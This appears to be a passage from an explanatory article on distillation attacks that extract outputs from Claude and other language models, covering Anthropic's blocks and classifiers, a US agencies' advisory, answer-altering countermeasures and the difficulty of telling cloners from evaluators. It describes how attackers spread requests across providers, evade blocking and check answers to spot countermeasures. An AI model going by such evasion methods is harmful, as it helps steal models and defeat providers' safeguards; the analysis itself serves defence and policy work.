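- Anthropic bans accounts, caps their usage and charges for some blocked requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* (October 2026) reports that some bans came less than two hours after a campaign began.

The first part needs no detector, because if an account cannot read another organisation's reasoning, the service does not have to decide whether the account belongs to an attacker. This avoids false alarms but can inconvenience everyone. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software.

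The 90% to 99% reduction is hard to assess from outside, because Anthropic measured it on its own platform and could count only the extraction it recognised. The reduction would also look larger if attackers gave up on the reasoning and collected final answers instead. KultureGeek notes that attackers may have moved to other providers. According to Clubic, Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will withstand new methods.

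Anthropic also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but the press reports do not say what it is a share of. If it is a share of legitimate requests, a customer who sends 500 a day could have one blocked every two days. Since 24 September, that customer may also have to pay for the blocked request. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) of paid traffic, so the defence also costs it revenue.

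### What US agencies recommend

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

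The agencies advise providers to look for malicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, but the specific signs they list are about volume. One is a subscription with use far out of proportion to its price, which fits their claim that the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. The others are new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A provider can check for all of these without reading the queries, but a genuine new customer with a big project could show the same signs.

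They also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, but the evidence that this works is weak. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, three such methods changed clones' accuracy by about one point or less in eight of nine tests, and by 3.5 points in the other. The advisory itself says the accused companies check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

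The third recommendation is for model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records. The agencies say that attackers spread requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Comparing records addresses this weakness, which no single detector can fix.

The advisory says that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. This cannot be right as written, because the advisory dates R1's release to early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. The error is a reason to treat the advisory's details with some caution, but it does not show that the wider accusation is wrong.

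### What the accused companies say

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. By the end of September, OpenAI had attributed a core cluster of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but it was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the activity it saw. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claim that it had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model.

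The accusers also have interests of their own. They compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic's February report uses its findings to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. Its figures are counts of exchanges, which don't show how much any model learned from them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting models further.

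### Telling a cloner from an evaluator

Companies test language models before buying them, and researchers test models to compare them. Both send large numbers of questions on narrow subjects, often from public datasets. SeqKD's pool includes practice questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). An evaluator would send test questions from the same datasets.

Query volume does not reliably distinguish cloning from benchmarking either. The six tests that the October benchmark used to grade its clones contain 28,659 questions, almost 29 times as many as each attack sent. A company that ran all six tests on five versions of Claude would send about 143,000 requests, close to the number that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The monitors tested on real chat traffic also could not reliably tell the two apart.

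Some requests point more clearly to training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses against a set of criteria, which produces data for training another model. An evaluator who only wants to know whether answers are correct needs neither. But teachers ask for worked solutions, and many companies use one language model to grade another's output, so such requests are suggestive evidence at best.

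Providers can partly avoid the question by enforcing rules about who may use the model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so an account that hides such an owner breaks the rules whatever queries it sends. The provider can then ban the account without proving that it was cloning the model. It only has to prove that the identity is false, which it can do with payment and network records. This does not help against a competitor who signs up openly from a permitted country. A provider could also offer honest evaluators registered accounts with higher limits, as the bird service could for a museum.

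### How much of this is out-of-domain detection?

Very little of what providers report depends on the distance between a query and a model's domain. The closest match is Anthropic's observation that the prompts in the February campaigns differed from normal use, but Anthropic was comparing them with other customers' use rather than with the model's domain, and it combined this observation with network and payment evidence. The signs of heavy use in the agencies' advisory don't depend on what the queries contain, and the limits on moving reasoning apply whatever a customer asks.

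The classifiers for extraction attempts check each query for similarity to known attacks, whereas an out-of-domain detector looks for queries unlike the data the model was built for. The classifiers can therefore catch an attacker on the first request, without a window of queries or an account history. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic had teams inside and outside the company look for ways past its filters and fixed what they found. A new kind of request may still get through until someone recognises it.

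The original method should work better for language models with a narrow purpose, such as one that answers only questions about an insurer's policies. The insurer's customers have little reason to send thousands of algebra problems. The tests by Liu and colleagues on film reviews and news stories are also closer to this case than to a general chatbot. As with the bird service, the method would still struggle against a cloner who has plenty of real insurance questions.
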